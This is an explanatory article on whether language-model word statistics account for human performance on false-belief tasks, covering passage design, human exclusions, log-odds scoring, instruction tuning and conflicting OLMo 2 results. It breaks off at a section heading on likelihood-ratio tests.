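# Can text statistics alone explain how language models track false beliefs? The distributional baseline test

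## The false-belief task and the claim that text statistics explain it

The false-belief task is a psychological test of whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. In one written version, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. When Sean comes back, where does he think the book is? Someone who tracks Sean's belief will answer "in the box" rather than "in the basket", where the book really is.

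Some large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give the box a higher probability when Sean missed the move than when he watched it. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, so people might acquire the same ability from the patterns of words they hear and read. The distributional baseline test examines that possibility by giving the same stories to people and to a language model, then checking whether the model's word probabilities account for the people's answers. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the test to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated it with 41 models whose parameters anyone can download, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. None of the models fully accounted for the human effect.

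### What the task measures

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, children between three and nine watched two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and somebody moved it while the character was away. The children had to point to where the character would look after returning. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both sketches, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains few of the errors, since the four-to-six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases.

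Children around the world go through the same change, typically in the preschool years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Younger children consistently say that the character will look where the object really is.

The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Sean had watched Anna move the book to the basket, he would look there, and a child with no idea of belief could answer correctly by naming the place where the book is. If Sean misses the move, that method gives the wrong answer. Bloom and German (2000) reason that a child who predicts the mistaken search understands that a person's mental state causes the action, whatever the state of the world. They also point out that the child has to follow two characters, work out that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both places, so a child may fail for reasons that have little to do with beliefs.

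Psychologists also disagree about what success on the task shows. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe a dispute over whether children of four and older reason about beliefs or use simpler rules of thumb. Puzzling results from control stories, in which the character sees everything, have added to doubts that the children reason about beliefs.

The stories for language models include such controls. Trott and colleagues wrote each story in a False Belief version, where the character misses the move, and a True Belief version, where the character sees it. They call this difference the character's knowledge state. They also varied some other details of wording, for a total of 192 passages. The box, where the book began, is the Start location, and the basket is the End location.

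### How children might learn about beliefs from language

One explanation for the change in the preschool years is that children learn about beliefs partly from language. Supporters of this language-exposure hypothesis point to verbs such as "know" and "believe", to conversation, and to sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". Linguists call the clause after "thought" a sentential complement.

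De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, explain why that piece of grammar might matter. A complement lets a speaker put a false statement inside a true sentence. Suppose Miriam bought her bread in a shop. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can still be true, while "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" cannot. Three-year-olds have trouble with this. When they hear that a woman said she found her slipper, and then see that she really found a mouse, they report that she said she found a mouse.

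Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003) tested whether learning sentences with complements improves children's false-belief performance or whether the two abilities just develop at the same age. They trained English-speaking children aged three to nearly five. Children who practised with complements or directly on false beliefs got better at false-belief tasks. Children who practised with relative clauses, which also put one clause inside another, did not improve.

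Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the study in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?* The complement training contained only two genuine complements, because most of its sentences used direct speech ("The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'"). The final test also used complements in its questions, so the training may only have helped children understand the questions. In their own experiment, they kept complements out of the tests. They gave 76 three-year-olds the same games over about four weeks and varied only the experimenter's sentences, which were either plain ("That's a tiger") or contained "I think that" or "He thinks that". Children who heard the "I" sentences progressed more than those who heard the plain ones (p = 0.02). Those who heard the "he" sentences showed no reliable advantage, though earlier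 work had suggested that third-person sentences would help more. The experiment is fair evidence that complements help, though it does little to show why.

Parts of language other than grammar also seem to help. Lohmann and Tomasello, in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), found that three-year-olds improved after conversations about deceptive objects, even when the conversations contained no mental-state words. Children who saw the objects without any talk did not improve.

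Deaf children provide a different kind of evidence, because those with hearing parents often miss early conversation. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, review a comparison by Peterson and Siegal. Deaf children from hearing families, who had learned to sign late, passed an average of 1.44 out of three false-belief tasks, while deaf children with another deaf signer at home passed 2.73. The groups did not differ significantly in verbal ability, age or non-verbal IQ. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* followed adolescent and adult signers for two years in Nicaragua, where deaf people have developed a new sign language within living memory. Adults who had grown up with an early form of the language used few signs for mental states and failed a task that required little language. Signers whose language developed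 during the study also improved on the task.

There are two main rival explanations. Some psychologists hold that humans have an innate capacity for reasoning about beliefs. They cite experiments in which infants looked longer when a character acted against the belief it should have formed. De Villiers and de Villiers note that many laboratories have failed to replicate such findings. Other psychologists hold that children learn to reason about beliefs mainly by dealing with other people. These explanations can all be partly true, and some factors fall outside all of them. In de Villiers and de Villiers' study of 258 preschoolers, the ability to hold back an impulsive answer mattered as well as vocabulary and complements.

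Studies of children cannot show how much of the ability to track false beliefs could be learned from language alone, because every child who hears language also has some social life and whatever capacities humans are born with.

### What a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after Sean's story and the words "Sean thinks the book is in the", a model might give "box" a probability of 0.5, "basket" 0.3 and "although" almost 0. In training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that this word becomes more probable in similar contexts. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

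Early language models stored little more than how often one short sequence of words followed another. Modern models represent words as points in a space with many dimensions, which lets them handle sequences that never occurred in their training text. A component called attention also relates the words of a passage to one another, so "While he is away" can change the probability of "box" several sentences later.

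Such a model learns which words occur with, and after, which others. Researchers call these regularities distributional statistics. The distributional hypothesis about the false-belief task is that these statistics are enough to produce the human pattern of answers. It is a strong form of the language-exposure hypothesis, because it leaves out everything a child gets from language besides the words themselves, such as who is speaking and what they are looking at.

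Trott and colleagues reasoned in 2022 that GPT-3 could serve as a baseline for how much of false-belief tracking text statistics can explain. Its designers gave it no built-in notion of people or beliefs. If its predictions still change with what a character knows, that sensitivity can in principle come from text and does not strictly require an innate capacity. If its predictions also fully account for people's answers, exposure to language may be sufficient for people too. If they account for the answers only partly, people probably draw on a source that the model lacks. This inference holds only to the extent that GPT-3 has captured the statistics of language, and a better model might capture more.

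It also requires a model that learned from plain text. A base model qualifies because its developer trained it only to predict words. Most chat models are instruction-tuned, meaning the developer has further trained a base model on examples of requests and good replies, often with human ratings of its answers. What the model learns at that stage comes partly from the people who wrote the examples or gave the ratings. For this reason, Trott and colleagues excluded models tuned on human ratings, but their main model, text-davinci-002, had still gone through some instruction tuning. When they looked only at each model's most probable next word, text-davinci-002 was right on 73.4% of items, compared with 60.4% for the base model davinci. Some of the success they credit to text may therefore come from the tuning.

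How much instruction tuning matters seems to depend on the task. In a 2026 study of 41 models, Trott and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on accuracy, and a base model was among the best performers. But it made a large difference on harder, second-order problems, which require saying what one character thinks another believes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.09 on these problems and the instruction-tuned version 0.94. Base models failed at every size tested. A tuned model's high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of what plain text prediction can do.

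### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about language models and false beliefs often conflate three questions: whether a text-trained model responds to what a character knows, whether its predictions account for human answers, and whether it succeeds by tracking beliefs or by following shallow cues. Answering one does not settle the others.

To test whether a model responds to what a character knows, researchers compare how strongly it prefers the Start location in the two versions of a story. The Cognitive Science Society's blog gives the example of a friend who leaves train tickets in a suitcase. You move them to your backpack, either in front of the friend or while the friend is in the bathroom. GPT-3 consistently gave the Start location a higher probability when the character had missed the move. A model can show this sensitivity and still get many answers wrong. For instance,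 it might favour the backpack in both versions, but less strongly when the friend missed the move.

Accounting for human answers is much harder. Researchers test whether knowing if the character saw the object move helps them predict people's answers when they already have the model's probabilities for the passage. If it does, people are responding to the character's knowledge in a way that those probabilities don't capture. Even a model that answers every story correctly could account poorly for human answers, because people make mistakes on these stories and the model could fail to predict those mistakes.

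A model can pass a false-belief task without tracking what anyone knows if it relies on a shallow cue, a feature of the wording that happens to go with the right answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a well-known exchange on this point between Michal Kosinski and Tomer Ullman. Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman then made small changes to tasks of this kind. In one task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and no longer has a false belief. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks and failed the altered ones.

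That looks like reliance on a familiar story pattern, but a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag and may instead know too little about what people can see through.

The word "thinks" is a subtler cue. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares endings that state a belief ("thinks the book is in the") with endings that only imply one ("goes to get the book from the"). Stating the belief helped models in False Belief stories and hurt them in True Belief stories. A model that links "thinks" with being mistaken would show this pattern, and a test with only False Belief stories would overestimate its ability to track beliefs.

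### Two meanings of "statistics alone"

The claim that statistics alone explain a model's success can mean that the model learned only from text, which concerns where the ability came from, or that it answers by shallow cues, which concerns how the ability works. People often infer the second from the first, but that inference is not valid. Someone who learns the layout of a foreign city entirely from guidebooks may still form a usable mental map. Similarly, a record of who was in the room would help a model predict the last word of many stories. Next-word training does not rule out that the model's parameters come to hold such a record, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

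Infants may also rely on shallow cues, even though they learn from physical and social experience rather than text. Some psychologists suspect that infants in false-belief experiments follow a simple rule, such as that people go to where they last saw an object.

Trott and colleagues accept that their GPT-3 result fits more than one view. Someone who judges minds by behaviour, a position they call the "duck test", can take it as evidence that the model has some ability to reason about beliefs. Someone who denies in advance that a language model could do so will take it as evidence that the false-belief task is a flawed measure. They endorse neither view. The distributional baseline test could not decide between the two, because it compares a model's predictions with human answers, and even a perfect match would not show how the model produced its predictions.

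## Writing the passages and collecting human answers

The distributional baseline test requires passages that no simple trick can solve, and people's answers to them. Trott and colleagues produced both for their original study of GPT-3. Researchers have since reused the passages in at least four other studies, usually with the same human answers for comparison, so a flaw in this material would affect most of the evidence from the test.

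### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

The 192 passages come from 12 stories like Sean's. Each story has 16 versions, because Trott and colleagues varied four features with two settings each.

The passages vary in the character's knowledge state, which location appears first, which appears last, and the wording of the last sentence. This wording, called the knowledge cue, is either explicit ("thinks the wine is in the") or implicit ("goes to get the wine from the"). Each location appears exactly twice in every passage.

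*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) prints several versions of one story. David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David stores the wine in the garage (the Start location) and takes a drink from the fridge (the End location). In the False Belief version, he then goes out for snacks, and "while David is gone" Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. When David comes home, he wants to put out the wine. Someone who tracks his belief will say that he thinks it is in the garage.

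In the True Belief version, David "watches Marta move the wine" and then goes out for snacks, so the right answer is the fridge. He leaves the house and comes back in both versions, so a reader can't work out the answer just from noticing that he went out. The answer depends on whether he left before or after Marta moved the wine.

David's drink gives the writers a reason to name the fridge before the wine gets there. Without it, the garage would always be named first. To name the fridge first, they have David take his drink before he stores the wine. To name the garage last, they have Marta move the wine "into the fridge from the garage" instead of "out of the garage and into the fridge".

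### Which shortcuts the balancing rules out

Every passage names both places twice, so counting mentions produces a tie. Most other simple rules are right only half the time. The table shows the score each rule would get if all 12 stories were worded like David's.

| Rule | False Belief passages | True Belief passages | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the place named first | 50% | 50% | 50% |
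| Choose the place named last | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the place where the object really is | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Choose the Start location after "thinks", otherwise the End location | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the End location if the character "watches" the move, otherwise the Start location | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule about "watches" succeeds because the balancing doesn't change such phrases. The False Belief version of Sean's story includes "While he is away". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* prints another story, in which Ed either "watches" as Seana moves his keys or "doesn't see" her do it. A model could answer correctly by linking watching with the new place and absence with the old one, without working out what anyone believes.

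Balancing cannremove these phrases, because each passage has to indicate whether the character saw the move. People who do track beliefs rely on the same words. Writers can only vary the phrases so that no single one predicts the answer across the whole set.

The two versions of David's story also differ in ways unrelated to what he saw. For example, only the True Belief version contains "However". Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave people and GPT-3 six tests of reasoning about minds, including this one. They question how far worries about such differences apply to a model that never trained on the test's own items. Their point is good for "However", which is unlikely to go with true beliefs in ordinary text, but weaker for "watches", because in ordinary text people who watch something being moved usually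 know where it went.

### How people answered

Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them a dollar each. Each person read all but the last sentence of one passage at their own pace. The last sentence then appeared on a new page, and the participant typed a single word to complete it without being able to look back at the passage.

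They then answered two attention checks, also in their own words, about where the object really was at the start and end of the story. For David's story, the correct answers are the garage and the fridge in both the True Belief and False Belief versions.

Each participant saw only one passage, so nobody could pick up the pattern from earlier stories. But this also meant that each participant supplied just one word, which makes it impossible to tell whether a wrong answer came from careless reading or a hard passage.

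The researchers registered their exclusion rules before the analysis. They removed 13 people who were not native English speakers, 513 who got at least one attention check wrong, and 17 who completed the sentence with a word that named neither location. That left 613 people, 53% of those recruited.

An early draft of the paper gives 1,161 participants, but only 1,156 is consistent with the exclusions. The final paper gives counts of 313 and 317 for the two conditions. These add up to 630, which is the 613 people kept plus the 17 removed because their answers named neither location, so the authors probably counted the conditions before removing those 17. Anyone who reuses the answers should count them in the published data.

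### How much the exclusions matter

The 613 people who remained chose the right location 82.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% without any exclusions. Dropping only the answers that named neither location would have given 73.1%. GPT-3 scored 74.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two locations, and 73.4% when they used its most probable next word. Whether people outperform GPT-3 on accuracy therefore depends on the attention checks.

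Trott and colleagues used the checks to exclude bots and anyone who had not understood the passage. The percentages suggest that this was justified. If 55.8% and 73.1% were both calculated before any of the 1,156 participants were excluded, then about 645 people answered correctly and about 882 named one of the two locations. The 613 people who remained gave about 507 of the correct answers. That leaves roughly 269 excluded people who named one of the locations, of whom about 138, or 51%, chose the right one, which is about what guessing would produce.

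By the same arithmetic, around 274 people typed an answer that was neither location. All but 17 of them had failed a check or were not native speakers. A bot or a person who skipped the story would give answers like these. The excluded group may include some people who followed the story but failed a check, but there cannot be many unless the others did worse than chance.

The attention checks probably still raise the human average. They remove everyone who forgot either place, and people who remember both are also more likely to answer correctly about the character's belief. Jones and colleagues, who reused the 613 answers, accept that attention checks may inflate their estimates of human performance.

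Trott and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the check questions to see how it would fare under the same rule. It passed on 86% of the items, while about 55% of the native speakers passed. The two figures are not fully comparable, because GPT-3 had the whole passage available while it answered and people had to rely on memory, but they do show that a similar filter would remove a much smaller share of the model's data than it did of the human data.

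The exclusions affect the size of the human effect more than its existence. People who answer at random weaken the measured effect of the character's knowledge, but even the 73.1% figure is well above chance. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that people respond to what a character knows, but only attentive readers can safely be said to respond much more strongly than GPT-3.

Other evidence suggests that attentive adults can do better than 82.7%. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) reports that people performed at ceiling on a false-belief test. On newly written items, only five of 51 participants made an error, typically by giving a vague answer such as "He'll look in the room". Trott and colleagues' participants may have scored lower because they had to recall the story from a previous page, or because some inattentive people passed the checks by luck.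 Their passages also included True Belief stories, which *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* suggests adults find slightly harder than False Belief ones.

Mechanical Turk may be part of the problem. Jones and colleagues also used it for another of their six tests, and had to exclude 70% of the data. They judged the results unreliable and reran that test with undergraduates. They did not do this for the false-belief test, where they had excluded 47% of participants.

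### Whether the models had already seen the passages

If a test's material appears in a model's training text, the model may answer from memory, a problem known as data contamination. This would especially undermine the distributional baseline test, because recalling a memorised passage is not evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary language. If the training text also included the human answers, the model might match people's mistakes by copying them.

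GPT-3 had little chance to memorise the passages, since Trott and colleagues wrote them for the study. Jones and colleagues also looked for signs of contamination in GPT-3. They gave the model fragments of test items to complete, sometimes with a note naming the source dataset. A model that had memorised the dataset should come closer to the original wording with the note than without it.

The note made no significant difference on any of the four existing datasets Jones and colleagues checked, and GPT-4 found no near-exact copies among the completions. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since a model can be influenced by a text it cannot recite. Jones and colleagues also do not name the four datasets.

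The risk of contamination is greater for later models, because Trott and colleagues published their materials on the Open Science Framework, an archive for research data, and on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone collecting training text from the web afterwards could have included them. In their study of 41 models, they say that contamination is virtually impossible to detect in closed models, and they give this as a reason for using models with downloadable parameters. This only partly solves the problem, because many developers who release parameters do not release the training text.

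The Allen Institute for AI releases both for its OLMo models. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Tom Kouwenhoven and his co-authors used these releases to search the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the passages. They treated the enormous dataset for next-word training differently from the smaller collection of examples that the developer used for later tuning.

In the larger collection, the researchers set aside mathematics, Wikipedia, computer code and academic papers as unlikely to contain the passages. They then checked Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known links to the study's materials. They found seven matches, but none of the saved pages contained a passage. The website hosting the materials loads its files with a script, and the crawler had saved only the text that appears without running the script.

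The tuning data was small enough to search directly, with about 437,000 examples for OLMo 2 and three million for OLMo 3. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched it for exact copies of all 192 passages and their questions, found none, and concluded that the OLMo models were never trained on the test.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The search left out code and academic papers, but the passages are on GitHub and the original paper prints one of Sean's stories in full. A search for known links would also miss a copy on another website, and a search for exact copies would miss a paraphrase. The full set of passages probably did not appear many times in the models' training data, but the search cannot rule out that some passages were included.

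OLMo's training data almost certainly includes similar stories. Since 1983, psychologists have been writing about characters who don't see an object being moved, and the best-known version, about the dolls Sally and Anne, has much the same plot as David's story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text without such stories to find out how much they matter.

These stories are legitimate data for studying what a model can learn from written text, but they contaminate the data and distort the result if the question is what children could learn from the language around them, because few children hear descriptions of psychology experiments.

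### What a new study should do better

A new study should start with more stories. Rivière and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of the false-belief task might produce different results, and Trott and colleagues called in 2026 for a wider range of scenarios. Testing more models on the same 12 stories cannot meet that need, because any phrase that happens to help models will help them in every study that uses those stories.

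The new stories should also vary why a character misses the move. In their original paper, Trott and colleagues recommend a strategy that Marta Halina proposed for animal research. If an animal responds in the same way to closed eyes, a solid barrier and a turned head, it is more plausible that it understands that someone cannot see in all three cases. Stories for language models could likewise have David asleep, behind a wall or on the phone with his back turned. Some False Belief stories could have him watch something else, such as television, so that the word "watches" no longer indicates the answer.

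More answers per passage would help too. The 613 answers come to between 42 and 60 per story but only about three per passage. If each answer has an 82.7% chance of being right, three people will all agree on more than half of the passages, even though a fourth person might well disagree. This matters most to researchers who want to know whether models and people find the same individual passages difficult.

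Thirty answers per passage would reduce the standard error of each passage's accuracy from about 22 percentage points to about seven. The 192 passages would then need 5,760 usable answers. At one answer each, a study that lost the same share of participants as the original would have to recruit almost 11,000 people. Researchers could save money by giving each person several stories, mixed with unrelated ones to hide the pattern. If they still could not afford both more stories and more answers per passage, adding stories would probably be more useful, because extra answers about the same 12 stories cannot show whether the result holds for other stories.

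The attention checks could test participants on something other than the two locations, such as why David went out. This would still catch people who had not read the story, without selecting so directly for those who remember where the object was. Letting half the participants keep the passage on screen would show how many errors come from forgetting. The study should also report accuracy before and after each exclusion, for both people and models.

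To limit contamination, researchers can test the models before publishing the passages and keep some passages private for testing future models.

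## Reading a model's preference between two locations

Each person answered with a single word, while a language model produces a whole set of probabilities, which the test reduces to one number per passage. Trott and colleagues gave GPT-3 each passage up to the missing last word, took the probabilities of the two locations, and calculated:

log-odds = log p(Start) − log p(End)

Suppose that after "Sean thinks the book is in the", a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented. The natural logs are −1.20 and −2.30, so the log-odds are 1.10. The model favours the Start location when the log-odds are positive and the End location when they are negative.

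Subtracting two logs gives the log of the ratio, and the ratio here is 3. The log-odds therefore don't show how much probability goes to all other words. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give 1.10, though "box" and "basket" would then be very unlikely answers. Anyone publishing log-odds should also report the sum of the two probabilities so that readers can spot such cases.

Studies also use different log bases. Rivière and colleagues use base 2, which gives 1.58 for the same 0.30 and 0.10. The base doesn't affect the sign or the result of a significance test, but it changes the size of every reported effect. An increase of one unit means the ratio doubles in base 2 and grows 2.7 times in natural logs. Multiplying base-2 figures by 0.69 converts them to natural logs, so effects can be compared across papers.

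### Scoring the sign as right or wrong

Researchers calculate a model's accuracy from the sign of the value alone. A positive value is correct in a False Belief passage and a negative value in a True Belief passage.

This rule discards a lot of information. The table shows two invented models answering both versions of Sean's story.

| Model | Version | p(Start) | p(End) | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
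| A | False Belief | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | Right |
| A | True Belief | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.69 | Wrong |
| B | False Belief | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Right |
| B | True Belief | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.05 | Right |

Model B scores 100% and model A scores 50%. But the character's knowledge changes A's log-odds by 0.41, about four times the change of 0.10 in B's. Model A scores lower because it gives the box a higher probability than the other location in both versions.

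A model can favor one location regardless of what the character believes, because the location's name is a more common word or because the place suits the object better. In David's story, the garage is the Start location in all 16 versions, so a model that associates wine with fridges will have lower log-odds in every version. Comparing the True Belief and False Belief versions of the same story largely cancels out this bias, but scoring each passage by the sign of its log-odds does not. The statistical test of whether a model responds to a character's knowledge therefore uses the log-odds themselves.

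Accuracy is still useful because people's answers can be scored in the same way, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. If a model gives "box" three times the probability of "basket", and three-quarters of people answer "box", the model matches people exactly. But if "box" is correct, the model scores 100% on that passage and people score 75%, because scoring by sign counts only the model's more probable location, while the human score counts every person's answer. Researchers could instead score the most common human answer to each passage, but with only about three answers per passage, that would be a rough measure.

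### Locations made of several tokens

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and a language model predicts one token at a time. If the tokeniser splits "toolbox", one of the locations in the test, into "tool" and "box", the model might give "tool" a probability of 0.20 and then give "box" a probability of 0.60 after "tool". The probability of the whole word is then 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so Trott and colleagues add the log probabilities of a location's tokens, as they did for GPT-3.

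The sum is slightly too high for many models, as Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, explain. The tokenisers of the GPT models and many others mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The probability of the token "mark" therefore includes cases where the next token turns it into "marker". Pimentel and Meister found this error in several recent studies of language, and they correct it as follows:

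p(word) = p(its tokens) × p(a new word begins after it) ÷ p(a new word begins in its place)

The first of the two extra terms removes longer words such as "marker". The second allows for the chance that the text before the word was unfinished. In both terms, the end of the text counts as the beginning of a new word.

In the false-belief task, the second extra term cancels because both locations follow the same text. Only the chance that each word ends where it should can change the log-odds. Suppose 2% of the probability after "box" goes to continuations such as "boxes", and 10% after "basket" goes to continuations such as "basketball". Without the shared term, the corrected probabilities are 0.294 and 0.090, and the log-odds rise from 1.10 to 1.18.

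A change of that size can reverse an answer only when the model gave the two locations nearly equal probabilities. Both versions of a story use the same two location words, so the change should be similar in each and would barely affect the comparison between them. Pimentel and Meister also found small effects when they repeated earlier analyses of how long people take to read each word. The corrected probabilities predicted reading times slightly but consistently better, and the earlier studies' conclusions did not change.

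The correction could do more harm in this task if researchers handle punctuation badly. The location is the last word of its sentence, so a full stop is a very likely next token. Pimentel and Meister point out that researchers have to decide whether punctuation marks the end of a word. If they count only tokens that begin with a space, the correction treats "box." as though the word "box" were unfinished. Suppose the chance of a space coming next is 0.20 after "box" and 0.10 after "basket". The correction would then raise the log-odds of "box" over "basket" by 0.69, for reasons unrelated to where Sean thinks the book is.

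Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied the correction in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. They describe each location as a "whitespace-delimited unit", so it is not entirely clear how they treated full stops.

### Comparing two words or letting the model answer

Researchers can also let the model produce a word, as people do. GPT-3 got 141 passages right (73.4%) when Trott and colleagues did this, and 143 (74.5%) when they compared the two locations directly.

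Letting the model answer with any word can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, at least when each location is a single token. If the right location is the most probable word, it is also more probable than the other location. The free choice scores lower only when a third word is more probable than both locations, which seems to have happened in about two passages. GPT-3's most probable word was therefore nearly always one of the two locations, and comparing only those two did not raise its score much.

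Comparing the probabilities of the two locations directly is better for the distributional baseline test because it produces a graded number, which shows how close the other location came. A single word doesn't show this, but researchers have to use the words when developers of closed models don't provide the probabilities, as some do not.

The wording of the prompt could matter more for instruction-tuned models, for which a passage that breaks off mid-sentence is an unusual input. Trott and colleagues (2026) gave all models the same unfinished passages to keep the comparison equal, but recognised that this might disadvantage the tuned models.

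They therefore retested the 21 instruction-tuned models by putting each passage in a user's message, in the format the model was trained on, and ending it with a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" They then supplied the beginning of the reply, "David thinks the wine is in the", and calculated the log-odds for the next word as before.

Average accuracy was 62% with the question and 59.4% with the unfinished sentence (p = 0.03), a difference of about five passages per model. The best models did not improve with the question, and the highest score in either format came from sentence completion. The format therefore matters for a typical tuned model but does not explain why the best ones scored below people. The models still had to answer the question immediately, so the result doesn't show what they could do if they wrote out some reasoning first.

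### Which models can stand for text statistics

Researchers needed a model that learned from plain text, but for some time these base models did poorly on tests of this kind. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van Dijk et al., 2023) compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on advanced tests of reasoning about minds. Base models mostly failed, even with specially written prompts, while instruction-tuned GPT models often did better than the children.

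Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helps because it rewards cooperative communication, which requires taking the other person and the context into account. If they are right, a tuned model's score can't be explained by ordinary text alone.

This objection applies to the original study by Trott and colleagues. Its main model, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, got 25 more passages right than the base model davinci. Tuning may not explain all 25, since OpenAI disclosed little about how the two models differed.

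The objection weakens the study's positive conclusion, that text can produce some sensitivity to beliefs, more than its negative one, that GPT-3's log-odds did not fully account for people's answers. Extra help from tuning should have made the negative result harder to obtain. That result is still somewhat uncertain, because tuning can also distort a model's probabilities and make them match human answers less well.

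Better base models have since eased the problem. The base model OLMo 2 13B did well in the 2026 study by Trott and colleagues. The top score was 74.5%, so a base model appears to have reached about the same accuracy as text-davinci-002 without separate instruction tuning.

The wider evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Trott and colleagues found no significant effect, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimate from 17 models that tuning multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.4. Their analysis allows for differences between model families but not between the 12 stories, so it treats answers to the same story as more independent than they are and probably overstates the estimate's precision.

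The label "base model" has also become less precise. After the main stage of next-word training, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 further in a shorter stage called mid-training. The model was still learning to predict the next word, but some of the text consisted of requests and suitable answers from FLAN, a collection of datasets designed for instruction tuning. The institute also publishes the version saved at the end of the main stage, which is the better choice for a researcher who wants the purest estimate of text statistics.

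### Two accuracies for OLMo 2 13B

The choice of version may matter a great deal, because two papers from 2026 give different results for OLMo 2 13B on the same 192 passages. Trott and colleagues report about 74.5%, or 143 right answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give separate accuracies for the four combinations of knowledge state and knowledge cue. With 48 passages in each combination, these correspond to the following numbers of right answers:

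| | Explicit cue ("thinks") | Implicit cue ("goes to get") |
|---|---|---|
| False Belief | 45 (93.8%) | 26 (54.2%) |
| True Belief | 9 (18.8%) | 43 (89.6%) |

The total is 123 passages, or 64.1%, 20 fewer than Trott and colleagues found. The papers differ in which saved version of the model they tested and in how they calculated the probability of a word. Scoring probably doesn't explain the gap, because both papers count the more probable location as the model's answer.

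The word correction is probably not the main cause either. Like Kouwenhoven and colleagues, Rivière and colleagues tested the model at the end of its main training stage, but they describe no correction. They also found accuracy only slightly above chance in False Belief passages with the implicit cue, and a late drop below chance in True Belief passages with "thinks". If the correction had caused the low total, their results should have looked more like those of Trott and colleagues.

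The remaining difference is the version of the model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures come from the end of the main training stage, while Trott and colleagues used the released model, which had also been through mid-training. Rivière and colleagues followed OLMo 2 13B through its later stages and found that accuracy on False Belief passages improved markedly with the implicit cue but hardly changed with the explicit one.

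An improvement of that kind could account for the whole difference only if it were very large. If the released model still got 54 explicit passages right, it would have to get 89 of the 96 implicit ones right to reach 143. Even with a perfect score on the True Belief half of those, it would have to get 41 of the 48 False Belief passages right, up from 26.

Two findings count against so large a change before instruction tuning. Rivière and colleagues attribute the greatest improvement in these passages to the tuning stages, which come after the base model is finished. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the start and end of mid-training and found no clear difference. They used a strict score, which counts a story version as right only if the model answers correctly with both cues. At the end of the main stage, the model got only 26 implicit False Belief passages right, so its strict score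 for False Belief passages was at most 54%. If it had gone on to get 41 right, and still got 45 explicit passages right, the score would have been at least 79%. That rise should have been easy to see.

Mid-training ends by merging several versions of the model into one. If Kouwenhoven and colleagues followed the separate versions but did not test the merged one, they could have missed a late improvement. This might explain why the results differ, but the published figures can't confirm it. The version of the model remains the most likely explanation, but the disagreement is unresolved.

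Someone could settle this by running the main-stage version and the released base model on the 192 passages, each with and without the word correction, and comparing the four accuracies. The test would be quick, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that even their largest models took only 15 minutes per experimental condition.

If the main-stage version scores 64% and the released base model 74.5%, then much of the base model's apparent success came from later training that included instruction data. The best available estimate of what a model of this size can learn from ordinary text would then be about ten points lower, and the objection to text-davinci-002 would also apply, less strongly, to OLMo 2.

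## Testing whether a model responds to what a character knows

Once researchers have the log-odds for all 192 passages, they can test whether the language model responds to what the character knows. If it does, its log-odds for the garage should be higher when David missed the move than when he watched it. The two versions also differ in other wording, so some difference in log-odds will appear by chance. Trott and colleagues therefore use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares two regressions, equations that predict each passage's log-odds from features such as the knowledge state.

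### How a likelihood-ratio test works

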